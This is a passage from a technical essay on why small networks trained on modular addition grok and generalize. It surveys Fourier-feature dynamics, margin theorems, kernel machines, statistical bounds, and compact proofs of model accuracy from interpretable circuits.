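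With weight decay, A grows only if it starts above λ/C. A neuron in which every frequency starts below this threshold shrinks to zero.

The objection about presupposing the Fourier basis is only partly fair. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so writing them that way assumes nothing, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* then shows that the frequencies evolve separately. The derivation from data adds a method for finding the right vectors for a new operation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* applies this method to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. The matrices for XOR share a different set of eigenvectors, called Hadamard vectors, whose entries differ only in sign. In networks trained on XOR, the neurons that grew concentrated on single Hadamard vectors. This is good evidence, because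 changing the data changed the features in the way the theory predicts.

The derivation also predicts which neuron functions will work. The push that survives is proportional to $c_2$, so a function without a squared term near zero should fail. Squaring worked well, while linear neurons could hardly fit even the training set. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with no squared term, generalized badly. The function that sets negative values to zero also worked, although it has a kink at zero and the derivation doesn't cover it.

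Another check compared the simplified equations with a real network, starting both from the same weights. About half of the network's 50 neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 percent of those neurons. This accuracy is less impressive because the modulus was 7, which allows only three frequencies, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

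### Missing pairs and wrong answers

The derivation needs the complete table, but the experiments modulo 113 used 80 percent of it. They also replaced a tenth of the training answers with random numbers. Four strengths of weight decay gave four different outcomes:

| Weight decay | Correct training pairs | Corrupted training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | 0 percent correct |
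| 0.0001 | learned | almost all learned | almost 100 percent correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | generalizes well |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

Most neurons shrank towards zero and a few grew, as expected from the threshold. The neurons that grew were concentrated on one frequency, and their growth came mainly from the correctly labelled pairs.

To deal with missing and corrupted pairs, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* compares the push from such a training set with the push from the complete, correct table. Averaged over the random choice of pairs and wrong answers, the main part of the push is the same except that it is weaker by the share of corrupted answers, here a tenth. Any particular training set adds an error. The error averages to zero, and its variance is at most proportional to

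$$\frac{(1-\rho)+\nu}{\rho\,p^3}$$

where ρ is the share of the table in the training set and ν is the share of training answers that are corrupted. With ρ = 0.8 and ν = 0.1, the part that depends on these shares is 0.375. For the 30 percent training set that Nanda and colleagues used, without corruption, it would be 2.33, about six times as large.

This step connects the formation of Fourier features to generalization. Training on a random part of the table moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as training on the whole table would. The network never trains on the missing pairs, but the pairs it does train on have the same shift structure and largely substitute for them.

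The guarantee is weaker than it looks, however, because one term in the error bound shrinks in proportion to the size of the weights, while the main part of the gradient shrinks with the square of their size. Starting from smaller weights could therefore make the error larger relative to the main part, unless the neurons' activation function has no linear term. In measurements, though, the predicted and actual gradients reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

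The run without weight decay shows the theory's limits more clearly. With λ = 0 there is no threshold, so by the simplified equations a single frequency should dominate every neuron. Instead, the network learned all its training answers and got no unseen pair right. The equations hold only while the weights are small and every answer has about the same probability, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not claim that they describe all of training. In grokking, memorization and its reversal happen after that early period.

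The same data statistics hint at why memorization starts quickly, with the loss on corrupted pairs initially falling faster than the loss on correct ones. In modular addition, two different pairs with the same first number never have the same answer. Corrupted pairs have random answers, so two of them sometimes share one, and a change to the weights that lowers the loss on one pair then also lowers it on the other.

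### Fourier features and the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, show that the network with the largest margin must use Fourier features. Their analysis does not follow the training process.

The standard for comparing networks is the margin, which for a single pair is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these values over all pairs in the data. Larger weights give larger margins, so the comparison is between networks of equal norm. A maximum-margin network is therefore the most efficient possible, in nearly the sense Varma and colleagues use for circuit efficiency. An earlier theorem by Wei and co-workers connects the margin to training by showing that, as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach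 the maximum margin.

Morwani and colleagues consider the complete addition table and networks with one layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. They prove that in every maximum-margin network, each neuron's three lists of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency, the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

A neuron that mixes frequencies contributes less to the margin for the same norm. In the proof, a neuron's average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of its amounts in the three lists. Suppose that putting a neuron's whole norm into one frequency gives a product of 1. Splitting the norm evenly between two frequencies divides each amount by √2, so each product falls to 0.35 and their sum is only 0.71.

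A network can get every answer right without Fourier features. Morwani and colleagues construct one that stores the answer for each pair of inputs, using two neurons per pair. One neuron squares a sum and the other squares a difference, so that together they respond only to that pair. The network's weights contain all frequencies equally. Its margin is lower than the Fourier network's, so they expect training not to reach it.

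In an experiment with p = 71 and 500 squaring neurons, training approached the theoretical maximum margin, and each neuron's input wave was almost entirely at one frequency. This confirms the prediction about where training ends. But the stored table would take 10,082 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that training would avoid the table in a network large enough to hold it.

The theorem depends on an unusual norm that sums the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay sums squares. Networks with ordinary weight decay and neurons that set negative values to zero still came close to the prediction, typically with about 90 percent of a neuron's power at its main frequency. The theorem also describes the best possible network without showing that gradient descent reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* partly fills this gap by showing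 that, while the weights are small, reducing the ordinary loss is nearly the same as increasing the average margin, even without a penalty on the weights. However, the theorem concerns the worst-case margin, which is harder to raise than the average.

Like most of the results on competing frequencies, the theorem is about the complete table. For a small part of the table, the most efficient network may be one that memorizes.

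### The same features without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) reports grokking and Fourier-related features in a learner that has no neurons and doesn't use gradient descent. The learner builds on kernel machines, which compare a new input with every training example and combine the known answers according to similarity to predict the new one. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't learn features.

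The Recursive Feature Machine revises its similarity measure in rounds. It first fits the training set exactly by solving a system of equations. It then calculates which changes to the inputs affect the outputs most, averaged over the training examples, and stores the result in a matrix. The next round uses this matrix to compare inputs, giving more weight to the directions that affected the outputs most, and fits the training set again.

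In experiments modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round, and the test loss hardly moved for the first eight. Test accuracy then rose quickly from near zero to 100 percent. During the early rounds, the matrix had gradually developed diagonal stripes. In the blocks that relate the first number to the second, each row became a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern, called a circulant matrix, is a weighted sum of shift matrices, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier vectors.

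For multiplication, the stripes appeared only after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Small neural networks trained on the same tasks developed the same stripes in the products of their input weights.

They then skipped feature learning by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix and giving them to an ordinary kernel machine. This machine did better than the one that had to learn its own features. The transformation also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5 percent of the pairs, networks with transformed inputs reached 100 percent test accuracy within several hundred epochs and with little delay, while networks with the usual inputs had not reached it after 3,000 epochs.

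These interventions on the features show that a learner with circulant features can generalize with hardly any delay and needs no particular frequencies. But the random matrix is random only in its entries, and its stripes already encode the circular order of the numbers, which a learner would otherwise have to work out from the training pairs. The experiment explains why the features help, but not how a learner gets them from part of the table.

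Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes exactly the Fourier algorithm, but this doesn't fill the gap. The proof assumes the complete table and a separate matrix for each possible answer, whereas their method learns one matrix for all answers. They only conjecture that something similar explains learning from a fraction of the pairs.

### Gradient descent, the norm penalty and the symmetry of the data

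Gradient descent, the norm penalty or the symmetry of the data can count as the cause, depending on what the outcome is compared with. The symmetry of the data best explains why the network has Fourier features instead of some other kind. A network trained on XOR instead of addition learns Hadamard vectors instead of Fourier vectors, and one trained on multiplication learns waves in the discrete logarithm. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for operations such as combining permutations, where the features come from the symmetries of that operation. Replacing the neural network with a kernel machine, by contrast, leaves the features much the same. By Woodward's criterion, the operation makes a difference to the kind of feature, but the choice between these two learners does not. Batterman and Woodward also start from the structure of the data when they explain why networks generalize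 on images.

Gradient descent matters more for the details, since it and the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. It is also how the symmetry of the data leads neural networks to learn Fourier features. The kernel experiments show only that another process can produce these features from the same symmetry.

Symmetry can't fully explain why the network generalizes instead of memorizing. All four runs in the weight-decay experiment were trained on the same operation with the same method, but one got no unseen pairs right and another got nearly all of them because the penalty on their weights differed. On Prieto and colleagues' account, such a penalty may work by preventing numerical errors, and this experiment doesn't rule that out.

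The kernel machine has no explicit penalty, but when it fits its data exactly, it returns the fitting function with the smallest norm, as measured by its current similarity matrix. Mallinar and colleagues also found that penalizing how strongly a network's outputs respond to its inputs could replace weight decay, and led to grokking where training without any penalty failed. So both kinds of learner are biased toward some of the functions that fit, though weight decay is not always the source of that bias.

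Symmetry and a norm penalty together are not enough. The networks Varma and colleagues trained had both, but lost the ability to add because they had too few training pairs. The error bound in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* shrinks as the training set grows, but it applies to the direction of early training and doesn't give the number of pairs a network needs to get the remaining pairs right.

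## A statistical bound for the same addition task

Statistical learning theory can state how many training pairs are enough, provided that someone first specifies which functions the learner might return. It does this through a property called uniform convergence. Sterkenburg and colleagues define it for a class of functions $\mathcal H$ by the condition

$$\Pr\Big[\,|L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } h\in\mathcal H\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

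Here $L_S(h)$ is the share of the training sample that the function h gets wrong, and $L_{\mathcal D}(h)$ is the share it gets wrong over the whole distribution, so the difference between them is the generalization gap. For a large enough sample, the condition must hold whatever the distribution is. Because the condition covers every h at once, it covers the function the learner picks, even though that choice depends on the sample.

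For a finite class, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the size of the gap in two steps. Take a single function, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Its error on m random examples is an average of m independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. With $|\mathcal H|$ functions, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most $|\mathcal H|$ times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's gap is at most

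$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

In the addition task with p = 113, a training set of 30 percent of all pairs has m = 3,830 pairs. With δ = 0.05, the bound for three classes is as follows.

| Class | Number of functions | Logarithm of that number | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions from pairs to answers | $113^{12{,}769}$ | 60,364 | 2.8 |
| Addition with the numbers renamed | at most $(113!)^3$ | 1,273 | 0.41 |
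| ka + lb modulo 113 | 12,769 | 9.5 | 0.04 |

(The derivation assumes independent draws, which could repeat a pair, but Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without repeats.)

The first bound is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. Getting the bound below 1 would take more than 30,000 random pairs, over twice as many as the addition table contains. Counting the possible settings of a network's weights gives an even larger bound. The embedding matrix in Nanda and colleagues' transformer holds 14,464 numbers, which at 32 bits each would alone give a bound of 6.5.

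The last class contains one function for each choice of k and l, including ordinary addition (k = l = 1) and subtraction (k = 1, l = 112). If a learner can return only these functions and gets every training pair right, with 95 percent confidence it is wrong on at most 4 percent of the table. Zhao also proves a tighter bound for learners that make no training errors. A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of the table gets all m training pairs right with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so the proof only has to limit the chance that any such function in the class fits them all. The resulting bound is $(\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta))/m$, or 0.3 percent.

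Even this bound is very loose, because it uses only the number of functions in the class and ignores how much they differ. Any two of the functions agree on exactly 113 of the 12,769 pairs, so a + b is the only one that can fit 3,830 correctly labelled pairs, and the true error is zero.

### The class comes before the sample

The bound is not valid if we take the class from the trained circuit. The first step of the derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a function chosen independently of the sample, whereas training chooses a function because it fits the sample. Suppose someone inspected the network, found that it computes a + b, and declared that the class contains only this function. The formula would give 0.02. It would also give 0.02 for the network at epoch 1,400, using a class that contains only the memorizer's function. That network had fitted its training pairs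 but still failed on most of the rest, so the real gap is about 0.7.

For the same reason, nobody can get the 0.04 by finding a Fourier circuit and then choosing the class ka + lb. If the class were chosen beforehand, from knowledge of the task or from circuits in earlier networks trained on other samples, the bound would hold for any new network whose function belonged to it. But the transformer can also memorize, so the class of functions it could learn is much larger, which again raises the training question of why it ends up in the small class. Checking that a network's function belongs to the small class would require running the network on the whole table or proving something about its weights, and either would establish its accuracy without the bound.

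The bound in the middle row of the table relies on a weaker assumption. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so before training it has no information that 5 comes between 4 and 6. A fairer class contains every table that can be made from the addition table by relabeling the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers in any way. The bound for this class is 0.41, or 0.33 with the sharper formula. Much of the strength of the 0.04 bound therefore comes from assuming the order of the numbers, which is part of what the network has to learn.

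### How much data small-norm networks need

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for networks instead of lists of functions. The networks have one layer of squaring neurons, and the paper studies two versions of the task. In classification, the network reads a pair (a, b) and picks one of p answers, so there are p² possible examples. In regression, it reads a triple (a, b, c) and outputs p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ possible examples.

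Mohamadi and colleagues first prove a limit on learning in the kernel regime, the early phase that Kumar and colleagues call lazy, in which the network behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed measure of similarity. Such a machine can't do well on addition unless it trains on at least some constant fraction of all possible examples. Below that fraction, its expected squared error is at least half that of a function that always outputs zero.

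The proof relies on a symmetry. If the starting weights are independent and random, renaming the numbers does not change how well the network learns, so a network that does well on addition must do equally well on every renamed version of it. A kernel machine with n training examples can only output weighted sums of n functions, each measuring an input's similarity to one example. These functions are fixed before the machine uses any of the answers. Weighted sums of the same few functions cannot approximate every renamed addition table, so n has to be large.

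Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that a moderately wide network in the kernel regime can fit its training set exactly. Together, the two results explain the first phase of grokking. They also explain why this phase occurs in so many architectures, since the symmetry comes from the task and the random initialization.

The kernel machines that Mallinar and colleagues trained on modular addition don't contradict the theorem. One revised its similarity measure using the training data, and the theorem covers only measures chosen beforehand. The other used circulant features, which already encode the order of the numbers and so break the symmetry.

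The second result concerns networks that have left the kernel regime and formed new features. Mohamadi and colleagues measure a network's size by its largest weight instead of the sum of squared weights that ordinary weight decay penalizes. They chose this norm because there is evidence that Adam and AdamW, the training methods most often used in grokking experiments, favour a small largest weight.

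For regression, they prove that about p² of the p³ triples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. With that many, every sufficiently wide network that fits the training set with a nearly minimal largest weight has a small error on the rest. For classification, the guarantee covers networks whose margin is close to the largest possible for the size of their weights. Their error rate is at most about

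$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{n}}$$

again up to logarithmic factors, so the required number of pairs grows like $p^{5/3}$ instead of p². The proof adds random noise to all the weights and shows that the logits move little compared with the margin. Roughly speaking, weights that tolerate noise need less precision to describe, so the class behaves like a smaller one.

These theorems describe how the number of training pairs required grows with p, and they give little information about any particular network. At p = 113, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,640. Even without the hidden factors, the formula would allow an error rate of 83 percent for the 3,830 pairs that Nanda and colleagues used. The lower bound establishes only that some constant fraction exists, so it doesn't settle whether 30 percent is too little for a kernel machine. The advantage of small-norm networks appears as p increases. In their classification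 experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues trained on $2p^{5/3}$ pairs, which is 41 percent of the table for p = 113 but would be 20 percent for p = 1,009.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the parts that the theorems leave open by tracking how far the network's similarity measure moved from its starting value, in their own networks and in a one-layer transformer. It hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. This agrees with the theory, but it is only an observation.

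They also tried smaller starting weights. Small weights have to grow a lot before the network can fit anything, so the network should leave the kernel regime before it fits the training data. As they reduced the starting weights, the delay between fitting and generalizing shrank and eventually disappeared, although the network took longer to generalize overall. The largest weight after training did not grow with p, which suggests that gradient descent finds networks of the kind the upper bound covers. In the regression experiments, this required a small explicit penalty, because a few weights grew without one.

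The lower bound applies only to squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still giving the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for accuracy but leave the proof to others.

A more specialized class of networks can need less data. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) reports that about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for any fixed-width network that has sine neurons and minimizes its training error. These networks are periodic by design, whereas an ordinary network has to learn the periodicity.

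### What the sample size adds, and what the class leaves out

The formula for the Fourier circuit has no term for the training set, so it can't be used to work out how many pairs are enough. The statistical bounds include such a term, and they hold for every network in the class, whichever frequencies it uses. The results from Mohamadi and colleagues can be used to work out how the required amount of data changes when p doubles, which can't be learned by dissecting networks with p = 113, however many are examined.

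The bound doesn't explain how any particular network adds. It also can't show that a network will fail to generalize. The guarantee weakens as the training set shrinks, but a weaker guarantee doesn't imply failure. Evidence of failure has to come from lower bounds, like the one for the kernel regime, or from experiments like ungrokking.

A small gap is no use if every network in the class has a high training error, so Mohamadi and colleagues also have to prove that some network with small weights gets the whole table right. They build one by hand from Fourier features, with 8p neurons and no weight larger than 1, in a construction that draws on the circuit Nanda and colleagues had found. Reverse engineering thus helped show that the class contains a solution, and the statistical bound shows that every other network in the class that fits enough data is nearly as good.

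### Why class size fails for large networks

For networks trained on images, it is hard to find a class small enough for the bound to be meaningful. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) measured how large the gap can be by training networks on random labels. A network with 1.6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images in ten categories without weight decay or other explicit regularization, matched every training label, whether the labels were true or random.

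The gap was 0.14 with the true labels and 0.90 with the random ones. A uniform convergence bound for this design has to hold for every distribution, including the one with random labels, so it can't be much below 0.90 and can't explain a gap of 0.14. Weight decay doesn't shrink the class of functions enough to help, because most of the designs that Zhang and colleagues tested could still fit random labels with it on. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows that in some examples with more parameters than data, every possible uniform convergence bound is vacuous.

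The same failure occurs on a small scale in the addition network that Doshi and colleagues trained without weight decay. It fitted nearly all of its training answers, 35 percent of which were random, and still added correctly. If new answers come from the same corrupted distribution, even perfect addition gets about 35 percent of them "wrong". The gap between training and test error is then about 0.35, and no valid bound on it can be smaller, even though the network adds correctly.

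With strong weight decay, by contrast, the network no longer fit the corrupted answers. Training error and error on newly corrupted answers were about equal, as classical theory predicts for a simple class. Sterkenburg and colleagues reserve the word "regularization" for trading some fit for simplicity in this way. They distinguish it from a bias that only breaks ties between functions that fit equally well. The theory of circuit efficiency describes this second kind of bias, because both of its circuits fit the training set.

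### Simple classes and simple functions

An explanation by tie-break needs a reason why the favoured function generalizes, and the usual reason is that it is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this step because the classical theorems are about simple classes rather than simple functions. The addition task shows that a simple class can have complex members. Suppose someone fills in 12,769 tables at random before seeing any data. Most of them can be described only by listing their entries, so they are about as complex as possible. But the class has as many members as the class ka + lb, so the bound on the gap is the same 0.04.

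A class with a simple description can also be very flexible. The functions sin(αx) have a single parameter, but for arbitrarily large sets of well-chosen points, some value of α makes their signs match any given labels. The simplicity of a single function is even harder to define, because it depends on the language used to describe it. For example, a renamed addition table looks patternless in the usual order of the numbers but is perfectly regular in another order. Mohamadi and colleagues prove a symmetry which implies that a network starting from random weights can't favour the usual order.

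This objection also applies to circuit research's explanation of grokking, which is that weight decay selects a low-norm circuit and that such circuits generalize. Varma and colleagues have evidence that weight decay selects such a circuit. But the claim that low-norm circuits generalize is about individual networks, and the classical theory has no theorem for claims of that kind.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove that networks with small weights generalize, but their proof first fixes a limit on the largest weight and then bounds the generalization gap for all networks within that limit. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that norm-based bounds in general use the norm this way, to pick out a class. The guarantee is also useful only because addition has a solution with small weights, as the Fourier construction proves. For a random table, a network would need larger weights to fit a growing training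 set, and the guarantee would become worthless. A low norm is therefore a sign of generalization here because of this fact about addition.

For modular addition, the theorem can fill the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, but it doesn't cover the networks that circuit researchers have mostly studied. Those are transformers trained with ordinary weight decay, while the theorem concerns squaring neurons and the largest weight.

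Another reply appeals to compression bounds, which give an individual network a better guarantee if it has a short description. For some large networks, these bounds are small enough to be informative. The description must use a code, or prior, chosen before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under that prior, which is an assumption about the task. A code that gave Fourier circuits short descriptions would work well for modular addition, but it would do so because it had been chosen to suit that task.

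It is also doubtful that the norm of a trained network affects its accuracy. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) discuss a linear classifier in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* whose error has a bound that depends on the norm of its weights. Doubling all the weights doubles the norm and weakens the bound, but doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. They conclude that the norm is an effect of the data and the training algorithm, so one shouldn't expect the bound to survive a change to the norm after training.

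Circuit efficiency avoids this problem by comparing norms at equal logits, but a similar one remains. Adding two identical neurons with opposite output weights to the Fourier circuit would raise its norm and make it less efficient, but the neurons would cancel and leave every logit unchanged. By Woodward's criterion, then, the norm of the finished weights makes no difference to the network's answers. The penalty on the norm can still affect which network training produces, so efficiency belongs in an answer to the training question.

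Results from image networks are another reason for caution. Dziugaite and colleagues tested how well 24 proposed measures, many of them based on norms, predicted which of two trained networks would have the larger generalization gap. Across more than 1.6 million comparisons, every measure failed completely for at least one kind of change to the training setup, though norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

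Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing images of handwritten digits raised the norm of a linear model from 220 to 390 but halved its test error. This shows that a low norm is not a sign of good generalization unless one also specifies how the input is described. It doesn't refute a claim about two circuits inside one network, because it compares norms under two different descriptions of the input.

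The classical theory also needs assumptions about the task, because every learner has to favour some functions over others and no preference suits every task. A defender of simplicity might therefore say that Sterkenburg and colleagues demand too much. They agree that the classical theory needs such assumptions, but only for part of the explanation. The class of random tables has a small gap whatever the task is, and only the claim that it contains a good function requires assuming that the class suits the task. The newer accounts need such an assumption even to explain why the gap is small.

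Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify it but endorse none. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is to point to the way people collect and organize data, which may leave simple patterns in a dataset. A third is to make assumptions about only one kind of data, as Batterman and Woodward do for photographs.

The last option fits modular addition best. The local assumption is that the answers come from an addition table, perhaps with the numbers renamed, and the Fourier construction shows that such a table has a solution with small weights. But this justification doesn't apply to other tasks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and co-workers, who argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from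 tabular data.

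## Proving a single network's accuracy from its circuit

A statistical bound needs a class of functions chosen before training. Another option is to leave out the class and prove something about one trained network directly from its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a circuit to prove that a particular network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly.

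The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a step for every input without explaining how the network works. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. Gross and colleagues look for proofs that are much shorter than brute force but still give a bound close to the true accuracy. They expect such proofs to require an understanding of the network, so a proof's length and the tightness of its bound can be used to measure the quality of that understanding.

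Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in that run. Because the argument holds for any weights, a proof based on a mistaken account of the circuit still gives a valid lower bound on accuracy, though the bound may be far below the true value.

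The program saves work by calculating only the parts of the network that the circuit covers and assuming the worst possible values for everything else. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that overwrites the unexplained parts with worst-case values instead of the usual zeros or averages.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had a single attention stage and no neurons after it, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. There are about 16.8 million sequences of four numbers, and four was the greatest length for which checking every sequence was feasible. With ten numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁸.

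The circuit has two steps. First, attention gives each number a weight that grows exponentially with its size, so a number gets on average about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. Second, in a step called copying, each number raises its own logit in proportion to its weight. For the sequence 3, 17, 40, 41, the number 41 gets about 77 percent of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. Even for 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets 53 percent. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000. Gross and colleagues worked this out on one network and then confirmed it with measurements on all 151.

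One of their proofs uses very little of this. They show that a transformer of this type must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so the program needs to check far fewer cases. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which only slightly lowers the accuracy it can guarantee because these networks nearly ignore order. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are.

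Shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers, and for this they need the rest of the circuit. For example, the attention that a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. The matrix that determines attention therefore has one component about 620 times as large as the next. The program can calculate with that component alone and put a limit on the remainder. Gross and colleagues devised 100 strategies of this kind, which makes 102 with brute force and the cubic proof. These are the averages for four of them:

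| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 percent | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3 percent | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2 percent | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simpler estimate of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9 percent | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed by the proof is correct. For brute force, these values are all 64 logits for each sequence. Proofs that leave fewer values unexplained tend to be shorter, but shorter proofs have looser bounds.

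The tightness of the bound depends partly on how well the circuit description fits the network. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention matrix with its largest component. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks where that component was more dominant. For the strategy with the clearest trend, differences in dominance accounted for 41 percent of the variance in the bounds.

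The circuit accounts for less of these results than it seems to. The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than brute force, but it relies mostly on the general form of these transformers and does not use the fact that the network attends to larger numbers. The sub-cubic proofs use that fact, but they reduce the work by only a further factor of 16, and the accuracy they prove is 25 percentage points lower.

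Testing a network on random inputs is an easier way to find its accuracy than writing a compact proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 random sequences would give the accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. This is more precise than the cubic proof's bound, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. A proof's bound is certain, however, and the proof also tests the explanation of the network.

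### Small errors that add up

The bounds get looser mainly because of small errors with no known structure. The attention matrix is the product of four other matrices. Replacing that product with its largest component causes only a small error, but multiplying the four matrices takes time. An even shorter proof would simplify each matrix separately, without multiplying them, which would introduce a small error in each. Because it isn't known how these errors combine, the bound has to allow for the worst case, in which they reinforce each other as much as possible. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees only a trivial accuracy.

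Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper networks. They suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst ones, but that would give up the certainty that distinguishes a proof from a random test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs for judging explanations because such proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But they add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger networks.

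### Matrices or cosets

Compact proofs have also helped settle a dispute between two accounts of the same networks, which had learned to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members and a way to undo each one. Examples include the numbers modulo p under addition and the permutations of a set of objects.

The three corners of an equilateral triangle have six permutations. Suppose the first permutation swaps the corners in places 1 and 2, and the next swaps those in places 2 and 3. Corner 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3, corner 2 ends up in place 1, and corner 3 in place 2. The order matters, because reversing the swaps would leave corner 1 in place 2.

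Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on several groups and studied the 120 permutations of five objects most closely. They concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each permutation of the triangle's corners is a rotation or reflection of the plane, so a 2 × 2 matrix can represent it. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and ab means b followed by a, then ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for ab. On this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

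$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the product is the matrix that leaves everything in place, and the score is 2. In the example with two swaps, the right answer is a rotation. The other two rotations (one of which leaves every corner where it is) score −1, and the three reflections score 0. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier circuit is a special case.

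The evidence was similar to that for the Fourier circuit. In the main network, traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) for the more important family raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, far above the loss of 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Deleting the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not affect the loss.

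*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup but concluded that the networks work with cosets. In the triangle, one coset contains the two permutations that take corner 1 to place 3. A neuron can detect whether ab is in this coset. Its weight for b depends only on where b takes corner 1, and its weight for a depends only on which corner a takes to place 3. Suppose the weights for a are 1, 0 and −1 for the three possible corners, and the weights for b are the same with the signs reversed.

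If b takes corner 1 to some place and a takes the corner in that place to place 3, the two weights cancel and the neuron outputs zero. In the example, b takes corner 1 to place 2, and a takes the corner in place 2 to place 3. When the neuron's output is positive, ab can't be in the coset, and the neuron lowers the logits of the two permutations that are. Negative sums also produce an output of zero, so the network needs other neurons to cover those cases, and together the neurons rule out every wrong answer.

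Stander and colleagues also intervened on their networks, 128 of which had learned the permutations of five objects. Removing the neurons whose weights didn't follow any coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of those 128. Reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs of both inputs' weights left it at 100 percent, as expected if the neurons work by cancellation. Replacing the neurons' function with the absolute value, which gives a positive output whenever the weights fail to cancel, lowered the loss. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrix is a single number that shows whether a permutation is even or odd. They also proved that counting shared cosets would make the logits correlate with traces.

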